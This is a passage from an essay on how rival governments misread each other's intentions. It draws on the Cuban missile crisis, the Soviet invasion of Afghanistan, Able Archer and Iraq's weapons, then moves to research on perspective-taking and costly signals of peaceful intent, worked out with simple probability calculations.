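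The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, met Kennedy on 18 October. Kennedy already knew about the missiles, and his advisers were secretly debating whether to bomb the launch sites, but he did not tell Gromyko that he knew. The next day Gromyko (1962), in *Telegram from Soviet Foreign Minister A.A. Gromyko to the CC CPSU*, reported that the situation was "completely satisfactory" and that an American military adventure against Cuba was "almost impossible to imagine". He had reason to think so, since American officials had told him that they had no plans to intervene, a Gallup poll showed that most Americans opposed intervention, and Congress had gone into recess.

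On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade. The Soviet leaders had begun meeting before they knew what he would say. According to an aide's notes in the Presidium of the CPSU Central Committee's *Protocol No. 60* (1962), the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, guessed that the speech was "a pre-election stunt". Khrushchev agreed, but also feared that the Americans might attack and start a large-scale war. He said he had never wanted one and had meant only to "intimidate and restrain the USA vis-à-vis Cuba". Two days later, according to Hilsman's *Memorandum from Hilsman to Rusk, October 26*, he complained to an American businessman that Kennedy was younger than his own son, and said that Kennedy's predecessor, Dwight Eisenhower, would have handled things differently.

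Khrushchev's aims in sending the missiles are harder to establish. On 30 October he told the Czechoslovak leader, Antonín Novotný, that he had sent them to save Cuba, and that they had "provoked them too much". The *Minutes of Conversation between the Delegations of the CPCz and the CPSU* (1962) show him presenting the withdrawal as a victory, and his account isn't wholly reliable. He said Kennedy had seemed aggressive about Cuba when he met Gromyko, which is hard to reconcile with the cable Gromyko sent the day after the meeting. But Khrushchev had also spoken of protecting Cuba on 22 October, in private and before he had a retreat to explain. He may have had further aims, including concessions over Berlin. A historian interviewed by HistoryNet says Khrushchev told the West German ambassador that he would have a crisis in November and get what he wanted.

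The Americans had given Khrushchev grounds to fear an invasion of Cuba. They were running a covert campaign against Castro called Operation Mongoose, and in July 1962 a Pentagon paper for the campaign listed, as a serious option, using a provocation and then overthrowing Castro by force (Thomas Blanton, introduction to a volume of documents from the Cold War International History Project, 2024). After American officials released the first Mongoose files in 1989, McNamara said that if he had been a Cuban leader, he might have expected an American invasion. Khrushchev may still have exaggerated the danger, because the paper listed an invasion as an option and did not record a decision to carry it out.

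Washington's analysts therefore missed a threat. They were largely right about why Moscow was arming Cuba but wrong about how much risk Khrushchev would take. Western leaders had made the opposite mistake about Stalin in Korea. Khrushchev also missed a threat, because he didn't foresee how the United States would respond.

Both governments were also unaware of dangers among their own forces and their rival's. McNamara learned only in 1992 that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion. American destroyer crews dropped small charges near Soviet submarines to signal that they should surface, without knowing that each submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. On 27 October the captain of one submarine thought that war had begun and ordered his crew to arm the torpedo, but another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him down.

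### Afghanistan, 1979

Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in the last week of December 1979 and killed its Communist president, Hafizullah Amin. Zbigniew Brzezinski told President Carter that the invasion reflected "the age-long dream of Moscow to have direct access to the Indian Ocean". He also worried that the Soviet Union would intimidate Pakistan. His analysis helped lead to an American embargo on grain sales and a large expansion of covert aid to the Afghan guerrillas.

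The National Security Archive (2019), a research group that obtains and publishes government documents, compared his memo with the Soviet records. In March 1979 the Politburo debated the Afghan government's request for troops and refused it. Its leading members changed their minds after October, when Amin had his predecessor, Nur Mohammed Taraki, murdered. Brezhnev had embraced Taraki in Moscow only weeks earlier. On 27 October Amin met alone for forty minutes with Archer Blood, the acting head of the American embassy.

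Yuri Andropov, who ran the KGB, warned Brezhnev that Amin might be turning to the West and was hiding his contacts with the American diplomat Archer Blood. Yet broadcasts in Kabul had led with news of their meeting that day, though they didn't report what the two men discussed. Washington also wasn't trying very hard to win Amin over. Blood's predecessor had recommended putting off any meeting with him, and Blood himself expected little to come of it. Still, Moscow had lost an ally this way before. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had expelled thousands of Soviet advisers in 1972, and his country later became one of the largest recipients of American aid.

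Lyakhovskiy (1995), in *Alexander Lyakhovskiy's Account of the Decision of the CC CPSU*, describes how a handful of men made the decision. Lyakhovskiy was a Soviet general who had unusual access to the defence ministry's files. At a meeting in Brezhnev's office on 8 December, Andropov and Dmitrii Ustinov, the defence minister, argued for sending troops. They said that:

- the CIA was trying to create a "new Great Ottoman Empire" that would include the southern Soviet republics;
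- American Pershing missiles in Afghanistan could threaten the Soviet space centre at Baikonur;
- Pakistan and Iraq might use Afghan uranium to make nuclear weapons;
- Pakistan might annex northern Afghanistan.

Marshal Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, called the plan to invade Afghanistan reckless. Ustinov, the defence minister, asked him whether he was going to teach the Politburo. Another general, who knew the Afghan army well, told Ustinov that the KGB had exaggerated how bad the situation was. On 12 December 1979, the Politburo members who were present signed, without debate, a handwritten page in which Afghanistan was "A" and the invasion was "measures".

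This list of reasons may not cover all the Soviet motives. Lyakhovskiy published it sixteen years later, and it ends with "and so on". The two men were also trying to persuade Brezhnev, so they may have picked the arguments most likely to frighten him. But they had little reason to hide from each other an ambition to reach the Indian Ocean, and the list doesn't mention one.

Washington therefore overestimated Moscow's aims in invading Afghanistan. Rodric Braithwaite, a former British ambassador to Moscow who wrote a history of the war, thinks that Soviet leaders mainly feared losing their position in the country. But they were willing to kill a neighbour's president and install another to keep that position, so Pakistan had reason to worry even if Moscow did not plan to advance to the ocean.

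Soviet leaders had also raised a false alarm when they took Amin's conversation with Blood as a sign that he might change sides. Their invasion then produced something close to what they had feared, because the United States began arming their enemies along the Soviet Union's southern border on a much larger scale.

### Able Archer, 1983

Historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders thought Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983, was cover for a real attack. The exercise practised the change from conventional to nuclear war. According to Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, its scenario began with a war in Yemen that spread to Syria and Iran, and the Soviet Union then took Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway.

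The CIA played down the danger in a 1984 review. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reexamined the evidence and concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015), which published the board's report, took it as proof that the war scare was real.

The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* lists some of the board's evidence. Soviet forces raised their alert levels during the exercise and lowered them when it ended, and the authorities suspended air traffic. The board also gave weight to reports from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain, who described the Soviet fears in early 1984. After the State Department released more documents in 2021, Kaplan's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) argued that the two countries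 had come closer to nuclear war than even historians had known.

The opposing evidence comes from the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles (2020) found that Warsaw Pact observers had watched Able Archer fairly calmly. He also found that Project RYaN, an intelligence programme meant to detect signs of a Western surprise attack, was nowhere near operational in November 1983, although accounts of the scare give it a large role.

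These two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. The board had to infer what Soviet leaders believed from what Soviet forces did. But a government that thinks an attack very unlikely may still raise its alert level while its rival rehearses nuclear war, because the alert is a small burden and being caught unprepared would be disastrous. Gordievsky's reports are closer to direct evidence of fear, but he was relaying what he learned inside the KGB and had no direct knowledge of what the leaders thought. Miles's observers could have been calm even if a few elderly leaders in Moscow were afraid. The best evidence would be a record of what Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, and those closest to him said to one another that week.

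Hines's witnesses long believed that an American first strike was coming, which is good evidence of a lasting fear among Soviet officials. Their memories of the early 1980s conflict, so those memories are much weaker evidence that the leaders expected an attack during Able Archer.

If Soviet leaders did expect an attack, they were wrong, and the CIA failed to notice how dangerous their fear had become. If Miles is right, the CIA's 1984 reading was more accurate than the board's, and the board was wrong to tell Washington that Soviet leaders had feared an attack.

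### Iraq, 1990–2003

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out early the next year. The United Nations kept economic sanctions on Iraq and required it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, partly because it believed Saddam Hussein still had such weapons. American forces captured his government's files and recordings, and investigators questioned his senior officials.

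Charles Duelfer led that investigation and had earlier been deputy head of the UN weapons inspectors. In *Chronic Misperception and International Conflict*, Duelfer and Dyson (2011) draw on his access to decision-makers on both sides to argue that neither government would have chosen this long conflict if it had known all the relevant facts about the other.

Saddam seems to have overestimated how much Washington was plotting against him and underestimated its willingness to fight. In captured recordings, he treats the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran, his enemy in the war of 1980–88, as proof of an American conspiracy. A week before he invaded Kuwait, the American ambassador, April Glaspie, told him that Washington took no position on his border dispute with the country. Although he already considered the United States hostile, he does not seem to have expected it to respond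 to the invasion with a huge army.

Washington's error about Iraq's weapons was a false alarm. George W. Bush and his officials said Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and ties to al-Qaeda (War on the Rocks, *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*). The invading forces found no such weapons and no active ties to Osama bin Laden. Saddam had ordered his officials to destroy the weapons in the summer of 1991.

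Hardly anyone in Washington believed that Saddam had disarmed, partly because he began by cheating. Duelfer (2010) writes that Saddam's highest priority was to end sanctions while complying as little and losing as little prestige as possible. He therefore gave the first inspectors little access and handed over only the most obvious missiles and chemical weapons. Within weeks, his officials were keeping inspectors out of places known to contain weapons materials.

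When Saddam then decided to get rid of the weapons, his officials kept no records that could prove it, according to *The Icarus Trap*, a War on the Rocks review of Steve Coll's history of the conflict. Iraqi security services harassed the inspectors, who had to work out how much Iraq had once possessed before they could tell whether anything was missing.

Iraq could show inspectors empty buildings, but it could not produce detailed records of destroying its weapons. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the missing records mattered. Suppose an inspector thinks it 80% likely that Iraq is hiding weapons, and expects any search to miss well-hidden ones nine times out of ten. If a search finds nothing, the inspector's estimate should fall only to 78%. Suppose instead that Iraq hands over detailed records. If an honest government could always produce such records, and a cheating one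 had only a one-in-five chance of forging them convincingly, the estimate should fall from 80% to 44%.

In 1995 Iraq admitted the extent of its past weapons programmes, including a biological weapons arsenal. The admission made inspectors and American leaders more convinced that Iraq was hiding something else, because inspectors now knew that Iraqi officials had been lying to them for four years.

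*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes the resulting trap. Revealing more would make the lifting of sanctions unlikely, but sanctions would also stay if Iraq kept denying everything. American policy gave Saddam further reason to doubt that honesty would end the sanctions. In 1997 the secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, publicly rejected the idea that they should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons.

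Braut-Hegghammer adds that Saddam had trouble controlling his own officials. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, and every leader faces it because subordinates have their own interests and cannot be fully monitored. Braut-Hegghammer also found that people inside the Iraqi government disagreed over what to disclose and what to deny. To an inspector, this disagreement and disobedience could look much like a plan to deceive.

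After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about looking weak to Iran than about how the United States would respond to his refusal to readmit inspectors. Steps that reassured the United States might have encouraged Iran to attack.

American officials were wrong about Saddam's weapons but less wrong about his ambitions. The postwar investigation concluded that he wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. It is uncertain how much the mistake about weapons contributed to the war. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq? (2023)* divides historians into a "security school", which thinks the Bush administration mainly feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and a "hegemony school", which thinks it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the hegemony school is right, better intelligence about the weapons might not have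 prevented the invasion.

### Are crises harder to read than long-term aims?

In each case, at least one government misjudged how it looked to its rival. American analysts assumed that Khrushchev knew how the United States would react to missiles in Cuba. Blood's report on his talk with Amin shows no sign that he considered how Moscow would interpret it. Saddam's officials destroyed weapons in secret and left the inspectors to speculate about what had happened to them. Governments know their own plans, so they can easily forget that a rival has to guess them.

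Very small groups also made the decisions, and they shut out or ignored people who knew better. A spy on the Soviet General Staff in December 1979 would have reported that its chief thought invading Afghanistan was reckless. An American who had read the Politburo's minutes from that March would have concluded, correctly, that Moscow did not intend to send troops. Within nine months that conclusion would have been badly wrong, but no document could have revealed the decision to invade in March because nobody had made it yet.

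That is a reason to expect governments to read a rival's next move worse than its long-term aims. Cuba fits that pattern, but in Afghanistan Washington could clearly see what Moscow had done and misread what it wanted. More time does not always help. Kennedy and Khrushchev had both begun looking for a way out within days of the blockade speech, and Khrushchev ordered ships to turn back the night of the speech. But the error about Iraq's weapons lasted for more than a decade, even with inspectors in the country for much of that time.

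Kent wrote in 1964 that in hundreds of cases official estimates had correctly predicted how a foreign government would behave. These four episodes include no such successes, so they cannot show whether governments misread crises more often than long-term aims.

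## Why do misreadings arise, and does taking the rival's point of view help?

A government rarely has a single view of its rival. Its leaders meet foreign statesmen and remember slights, while its intelligence analysts spend much of their time counting weapons. Yarhi-Milo argues that the two groups therefore judge a rival's intentions from different evidence. She calls this the *selective attention thesis*, and she used her 30,000 documents to test it.

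She compared it with two simpler explanations. According to the *behaviour thesis*, observers learn from costly acts other than arming, such as invading a weaker country or signing a treaty that ties a state's hands. According to the *capabilities thesis*, they look at whether the rival's forces are growing or shrinking. An arms control treaty could change opinions under either thesis, so she looked at timing. Opinions should change when the rival signs if behaviour matters most, and when it gives up the weapons if capabilities matter most.

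Yarhi-Milo thinks leaders are less systematic than either theory implies. A hawk who sees the rival make a costly concession can call it a trick or attribute it to a weak economy. Leaders also have their own theories about which facts reveal a rival's intentions. An official who believes governments start wars to distract people from trouble at home will treat riots in the rival's capital as a warning, while a colleague who doesn't will ignore them. Above all, leaders give great weight to vivid information, especially their impressions of people they have met.

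Two officials can reason soundly from the same evidence and still disagree. Suppose both watch a rival sign a treaty, and both think a peaceful state is twice as likely to sign as a hostile one. An official who had put the chance that the rival was hostile at 80% should lower it to 67%, and one who had put it at 30% should lower it to 18%. Yarhi-Milo, however, expects some leaders not to change their estimates at all after a costly signal, and others to change theirs a lot after a friendly conversation that a hostile leader could just as easily have had.

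### Chamberlain, Carter and Reagan

Britain in the 1930s should have been an easy case for the capabilities thesis, because German forces started out far weaker than Britain's and then grew at an unprecedented rate. The build-up led British leaders to ask questions about German aims, but they rarely treated it as their main evidence, according to Global Policy's review of *Knowing the Adversary*, the book Yarhi-Milo expanded from her article.

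German behaviour was alarming too. Hitler left the League of Nations, sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland, absorbed Austria, and threatened and then invaded Czechoslovakia. The more hawkish British officials took these acts seriously, while others dismissed them. All the decision-makers in the study relied heavily on private assurances and personal impressions. The prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, met Hitler three times in September 1938. He repeatedly relied on his own sense of whether German leaders were sincere, which helped keep him from changing his mind.

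As a result, British leaders missed the threat. They let Hitler's private assurances, which he could have given whatever he intended, offset a series of actions that were much stronger evidence of his intentions. Some scholars think Britain appeased Germany to gain time for rearmament, which would mean its leaders saw more of the danger than their policy suggests. Chamberlain may have both believed Hitler and wanted time to rearm, but if he had wanted only time, Hitler's sincerity would have mattered much less to him.

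British officials also disagreed among themselves. Vansittart, who had warned about Germany early, chose Sir Nevile Henderson as ambassador to Berlin in 1937, with the approval of Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary. *Two views of Germany* (2009), which contrasts Henderson's view of the country with theirs, reports that both men soon regretted the appointment. Yarhi-Milo's book chapter *British Decision Makers' Perceptions of Nazi Germany's Intentions* finds strong support for selective attention in this case, adequate support for part of the behaviour thesis, and only weak support for the capabilities thesis.

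Carter took office in 1977 hoping for better relations with Moscow. Over the next three years he received plenty of evidence of both hostile and cooperative Soviet intentions. The Soviet Union intervened in 26 conflicts between 1975 and 1980, and American officials expected it to be able to destroy about four-fifths of America's Minuteman missile silos by 1980 or 1981. But in June 1979 it signed SALT II, a treaty limiting each side's strategic missiles and bombers. Carter, Brzezinski and the secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, all knew this, yet they changed their minds about Soviet intentions at different times.

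The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was the turning point for Carter. He had personally asked Brezhnev at a summit in Vienna to stop intervening in Africa, and he took the invasion as a rejection of that request. Global Policy quotes Yarhi-Milo's account of his "anger, betrayal, and disappointment". But the behaviour thesis also explains much of Carter's change of mind, because Afghanistan was a full-scale invasion, unlike most of the earlier interventions. The intelligence agencies, meanwhile, inferred Soviet aims mainly from Soviet weapons, and members of the administration disregarded their estimates as politically useless.

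Opinion moved the other way under Reagan. In 1985 and 1986, he and his secretary of state, George Shultz, still judged Moscow by its past actions. Their views changed most sharply in 1987, after repeated friendly meetings with Soviet leaders. But the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was also making concessions that required real sacrifices at the time, so this case also fits both theories.

Yarhi-Milo finds strong support for selective attention and mixed support for the other two explanations. Leaders paid more attention to a rival's actions than to its weapons, as the behaviour thesis predicts. But that thesis cannot explain why leaders and analysts in the same government relied on different evidence, or why colleagues disagreed about which actions mattered.

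The evidence comes from only three cases, all of democracies judging dictatorships, because dictatorships' records are too thin to study their judgments in the same way. Yarhi-Milo's theory also can't predict when a leader will change his mind. The theory allows that vivid impressions can help as well as mislead. Chamberlain's led him to miss a threat, but Reagan's made him readier to believe a Soviet leader who really was changing course.

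### Analysts and committees

Intelligence agencies concentrate on weapons partly because they can observe them. Armies live in known garrisons and have to hold exercises, and a table of missile numbers looks scientific. Yarhi-Milo thinks that analysts who know a great deal about a rival's forces then use that knowledge to infer what the rival wants. Even with an accurate count of Soviet missiles, they could badly misjudge Soviet intentions if the arms industry drove the number of missiles as much as Hines's witnesses said.

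Yarhi-Milo argues that analysts judge a rival's intentions by its weapons because weapons are what they know about. Organisations can also have an interest in a particular answer, which seems to better explain the US Air Force's long dissent over Soviet superiority. These two causes can be hard to tell apart from outside, since people may sincerely believe what suits their organisation.

Discussion among officials does not seem to remove such errors. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (Kertzer and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments on biases that favour confrontation, such as valuing a proposal less because the rival made it. Groups were just as biased as individuals, and more diverse groups were about as biased as uniform ones. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Kertzer and three colleagues found that groups at first judged an adversary to be more resolute than individuals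 did, and then changed their minds less when given new information.

### Mirror imaging

People who lack evidence about how a rival thinks often assume the rival thinks like them, and American planners and Soviet missile researchers both did this. This assumption, called mirror imaging, is especially tempting when it concerns something a government takes for granted, such as its own peaceful intentions.

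Psychologists have also described what seems to be the opposite error. People tend to attribute others' actions to their character and overlook the pressures on them, so they may see a rival's new missiles as a sign of aggression when the rival built them out of fear. Oddly, Americans could assume that Soviet leaders reasoned like Americans and also had evil purposes.

Acheson's misreading of China in 1950 shows how mirror imaging can lead to a false alarm. He assumed the Chinese believed what he did, and so he mistakenly saw their aims as threatening.

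Two rivals can also hold much the same unflattering picture of each other. Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph for the US Army War College, cites the American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who had visited the Soviet Union and spoke some Russian. In 1961 he reported that the Soviet picture of the United States was curiously similar to the American picture of the Soviet Union. He called this a "mirror image", which is different from mirror imaging. Abbe thinks it has happened again between the United States and China, since each describes the other as expansionist and revisionist. Both accusations could be true, so the symmetry alone does not show that either side is wrong.

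### Does strength make a state feel safer?

In *The Damocles Delusion*, the political scientist Caleb Pomeroy presents evidence that feeling strong makes people see more danger, whereas theories of international politics usually assume that stronger states feel safer. Psychologists have found that people with power over others pay less attention to them and rely more on gut feeling, stereotypes and existing beliefs. Pomeroy expected the same of people who feel their country is powerful.

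In July 2021 he asked 880 adults in Beijing to imagine leading a country whose neighbour was six months from its first nuclear bomb. He told all of them that the neighbour had a 10% chance of eventually using nuclear weapons against them. He told some that their own country was much more powerful and that an attack on the neighbour's nuclear sites had a 90% chance of stopping the programme. He told others that the two countries were about equally powerful and that an attack had a 10% chance of stopping it. Those leading the stronger country rated the neighbour about a quarter of a point more threatening on a ten-point scale. The effect was larger among people who already believed that other countries often had aggressive intentions towards China.

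Pomeroy ran a similar experiment with 1,434 Americans in May 2024 and added a third group, who led a weak country with a 5% chance of stopping the programme. People leading the strong country were slightly more inclined than this group to think the neighbour aggressive, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and much more willing to attack it, by 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. They also saw the situation as more urgent, were more confident in their own assessment, and were readier to take risky military action now to avoid losses later. Pomeroy treats these three answers as signs of intuitive thinking, and estimates that they account for 77% of the effect on support for an attack.

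That estimate is open to doubt. A leader with a 90% chance of success has a good reason to favour acting now that a leader with a 5% chance lacks, whatever their gut feelings. Pomeroy found that more intuitive thinkers tended to give the same answers, but his questions still don't separate instinct from opportunity. The rise in perceived hostility is harder to explain this way, because the odds of a successful attack have no obvious bearing on what the neighbour wants, but that rise was small.

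Pomeroy also looked for the pattern among people closer to power. In a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite, those who thought Russia had grown stronger also saw more of a threat from the United States, NATO and Ukraine. He then analysed 300 volumes of American foreign policy records from the Cold War (more than 142 million words). A computer model placed words close together if officials tended to use them in similar contexts, defined as the six words on either side. Words for hostile behaviour by the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong lay closer to words for American strength than to words for American weakness.

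Some of that closeness may reflect only what officials met to discuss. At a National Security Council meeting in March 1970, Richard Nixon called the United States "the first nation in the world in strength", and a senior Pentagon official worried about Soviet missiles. American strength and Soviet threats would both come up at a meeting about the military balance, even if feeling strong did not make officials more fearful.

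Weakness can cause fear too, as it did in Moscow when Soviet missiles were slow to launch. Pomeroy's experiments presented everyone with the same danger, but in reality weak states usually face more. His evidence therefore suggests that leaders who feel strong somewhat exaggerate a given danger, not that they are more frightened overall than leaders who feel weak. Even so, a government that pulls further ahead of its rival may not feel safer.

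### Imagining the rival's view

If people misread rivals because they are stuck in their own point of view, an obvious remedy is to imagine the rival's, which psychologists call *perspective-taking*. *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) tested this in parallel survey experiments on the public in China and the United States. In both countries it found the kind of thinking that feeds a security dilemma, in which people see their own side's actions as defensive and do not realise how those actions look to the other side.

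In experiments, perspective-taking changed the policies people preferred, but often towards escalation. Landau-Wells (2024) reviewed these experiments in *Effort versus accuracy* and reports that people who had seen the same action could become more or less aggressive, depending on what they already believed about the adversary. Quek and his co-authors conclude that perspective-taking can backfire when people feel that their identity or goals are under threat.

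An American who tries to see a dispute from Beijing's point of view has to guess what Beijing wants, and her guess will probably match what she already believes. If she thinks China wants to drive the United States out of Asia, the exercise may simply give her a more vivid picture of Chinese leaders planning to do so.

Other results are slightly more encouraging. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint that reanalyses data from surveys and experiments in China and the United States, reports that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation. In *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes*, Don Casler and Dylan Groves asked 6,292 Americans, in three waves, about a hypothetical treaty with China or India. Some first considered the treaty from the foreign leader's point of view, which modestly increased support for it, but the whole effect came from people with weak party loyalties.

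Casler and Groves explain on The Journal of Politics blog that support rose mainly because people felt more warmly towards the other country, rather than because they reasoned more carefully about its strategy. That may help a president get a treaty ratified, but it doesn't mean people understand the rival better. If the rival is exploitative, warmer feelings could cause people to miss a threat.

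Reminding people of reasons to be less afraid has not worked well either. In *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) asked Chinese and American respondents to consider factors that scholars expect to ease a security dilemma, such as economic ties, nuclear weapons, the difference between offensive and defensive arms, and the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's. They ran the experiments in early 2020 and again in mid-2023, and found that perceptions of threat were not easy to reduce.

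### Does more effort bring more accuracy?

These experiments measured what people wanted their government to do or how threatened they felt. None checked whether people who imagined the rival's view got it right, which is hard to check when the rival is a foreign government. Landau-Wells did measure accuracy, by asking Americans about other Americans.

She surveyed 839 people about either climate change or illegal immigration. Half of them, chosen at random, rated how concerned they were about each of nine possible harms, including bodily injury, financial loss and loss of status for their group, and how strongly they felt each of ten emotions. The other half guessed how people worried about the issue would answer.

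People worry about illegal immigration for different reasons, so there was no single right answer. Landau-Wells took everyone in the first half who had rated the issue's danger at 50 or more out of 100. She reduced their nine ratings to three underlying dimensions and drew a boundary around their answers. A guess inside the boundary counted as accurate, because a worried person could plausibly have given that answer. She also generated 500 sets of random answers to see how well people would do with no effort.

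On average, people guessed better than chance, but only because of those who thought the issue at least moderately dangerous themselves. Holding that belief made the odds of an accurate guess two to three times as high. In many cases, the guesses of people who did not share the worry landed inside the boundary less often than random answers did. These people still seemed to be trying, because their wrong guesses were closer to the boundary than random ones. They apparently had a definite but mistaken picture of what worried people were like.

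Political party and ideology did not explain the difference. Thinking about the worried people's emotions first did not significantly improve accuracy, although some scholars of diplomacy recommend it.

The people who guessed well could largely have done so by describing themselves, because mirror imaging works when the other person is similar. It helps little when a government's rival differs from it, or when an official cannot believe that his country frightens anyone. Such an official has the most to learn about the rival's fears, but if Landau-Wells's result carries over, he is also likely to imagine them wrongly.

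The survey result might not carry over to officials, who face rivals who may be trying to deceive them but also have far more time and information than survey respondents. Still, expertise may not protect them much. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens and found that their decisions differed less than political scientists tend to assume.

### Asking instead of imagining

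Abbe warns the US Army about a similar problem, which she calls the *perspective paradox*. The more a competition matters, the more a country needs to read its rival accurately, but the competition also worsens people's biases. When officials already feel threatened, imagining the adversary's point of view can make the adversary seem even more dangerous.

Abbe also examines how culture affects perception. In psychological research, Americans tend to explain behaviour by people's character and to project their own viewpoint onto others. East Asians tend to consider more of the circumstances and find it easier to adopt another person's viewpoint. Abbe thinks these differences probably do not translate directly into a competitive advantage, though they might suggest that Beijing reads Washington better than Washington reads Beijing. She also reports that Chinese observers see the United States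 more negatively than Americans see China, although American views may be catching up. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek likewise described security-dilemma thinking as especially pronounced among their Chinese respondents. However, average differences between populations are weak evidence about how a handful of leaders think.

Abbe recommends what she calls *perspective-seeking*: looking for information that could show one's picture of the rival to be wrong, and changing the picture if it does. She wants the United States to:

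- teach officials more about foreign cultures and languages, and send more of them to study or serve abroad;
- recruit people who can switch between points of view, including people from bicultural backgrounds;
- have planners test their assumptions, for example with a *premortem*, in which they imagine that a plan has failed and explain why;
- slow decisions down, because tired or hurried people rely more on instinct.

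In an experiment by Pomeroy, Americans answering under time pressure about a hypothetical crisis over Taiwan saw China as more threatening and aggressive. Giving officials more time might therefore reduce false alarms. But people who are less alarmed are not necessarily more accurate. If China did intend to attack, the hurried respondents would have been closer to the truth.

Kent's experience over Cuba suggests that training in how people misjudge each other is probably not enough by itself. Recruiting people who find the rival's fears believable might help an agency recognise a frightened rival. But those people could be slow to recognise an exploitative rival, so the agency would also need people who expect the worst, and a way to settle their disagreements with evidence.

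None of these experiments shows a technique that makes people better at reading a rival state. In the historical cases, new information sometimes corrected errors that reasoning had not. The U-2 photographs of Cuba did this, though they revealed missiles and not Soviet aims. Meeting the American Joint Chiefs helped Marshal Akhromeev correct his view of the United States, but Chamberlain still misread Germany after he met Hitler.

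## Can a peaceful state prove that it is peaceful?

A peaceful state can try to show its rival that it is peaceful, most simply by saying so. Powers and Strange (2023), in *Can Rising Powers Reassure?*, quote a statement that Xi Jinping released after meeting President Biden: "China does not seek to change the existing international order". A leader who did want to change it could have said the same, so the statement alone does not prove that China's intentions are peaceful.

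A gesture is a costly signal of peaceful intent if an aggressive state would lose more by making it than a peaceful state would. For example, a state that scraps the tanks it would need to invade a neighbour loses far more if it was planning an invasion than if it wasn't. A lavish summit reveals little about a state's intentions, despite the expense, because it costs peaceful and aggressive states about the same.

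### The dispute

Rosato is an *offensive realist*, meaning he holds that great powers must assume the worst about one another because no higher authority protects them. In his 2015 policy brief for International Security, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, he argues that the few officials who know a state's plans for using force have good reasons to hide or lie about them. Even a state that knew its rival's motives could not be sure it was safe, because a rival that wants only security may decide that the best way to get it is to eliminate the other state.

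He thinks a state's behaviour reveals little more. Great powers rarely disarm much, since doing so could leave them vulnerable and make them look weak. Buying only defensive weapons would be a clearer signal if governments could agree which weapons are defensive, but they failed to agree at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932. The chips and data centres behind AI are no easier to classify. Joining an international institution proves little when nobody can force a powerful member to obey the rules. Rosato's later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, examines several pairs of states that supposedly trusted each other, including Britain and the United States around 1900 and Washington and Moscow from 1985 to 1990. He finds that they stayed acutely uncertain about each other's intentions and competed for security.

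Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, is more hopeful, arguing that trustworthy states can reassure each other through costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe a related argument from Charles Glaser and others that a state unsure of its rival's intentions may run less risk by trying cooperation, because arming ensures a spiral of hostility even if the rival was peaceful.

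In *Correspondence*, Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) answered Rosato's article. Much of the disagreement depends on how sure a state needs to be before it cooperates. Rosato may be right that great powers can never be confident of each other's intentions, but cooperation can be worth the risk even when a state is far from certain.

### How much trust is enough?

Suppose two states each choose whether to cooperate or defect, for example by keeping or breaking an arms agreement, and neither sees the other's choice in advance. A peaceful state values the four possible outcomes as follows:

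| Outcome | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | R | 4 |
| It defects and the other cooperates | T | 3 |
| Both defect | P | 2 |
| It cooperates and the other defects | S | 0 |

Let *t* be its trust, meaning the probability it gives to the rival being peaceful. Assume that a peaceful rival will cooperate and an exploitative one will defect. Cooperating is then worth 4*t* on average, and defecting is worth 3*t* + 2(1 − *t*). Cooperating is at least as good if *t* is two thirds or more. For any values in which R is larger than T and P is larger than S, the condition is:

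*t* ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

P − S is the damage a state suffers if it cooperates with a rival that defects. R − T is what a peaceful state gains by cooperating with a cooperative rival instead of exploiting it. For the students with the red buttons, the threshold is three quarters. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, derive the same threshold in slightly different notation.

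As in that game, a state needs less trust if it has less to lose. Better defences that raised the payoff for being exploited from 0 to 1 would lower the threshold from 67% to 50%, while a disastrous payoff of −2 would raise it to 80%.

A state that has proved it is peaceful may still meet with hostility. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that cooperation in this game requires enough trust on both sides. Suppose everyone knows that state A is peaceful, but A thinks there is only a 50% chance that B is. A will defect out of caution. B expects this, so it defects too, even though it knows A is peaceful.

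### What a signal does to trust

Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is peaceful, well below the 67% it needs. The rival then makes a conciliatory gesture. As with the inspectors in Iraq, how far the government should change its mind depends on how often each kind of state would make that gesture.

If 90% of peaceful states and 60% of exploitative ones would make it, the government should raise its trust only to 50%:

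0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.5

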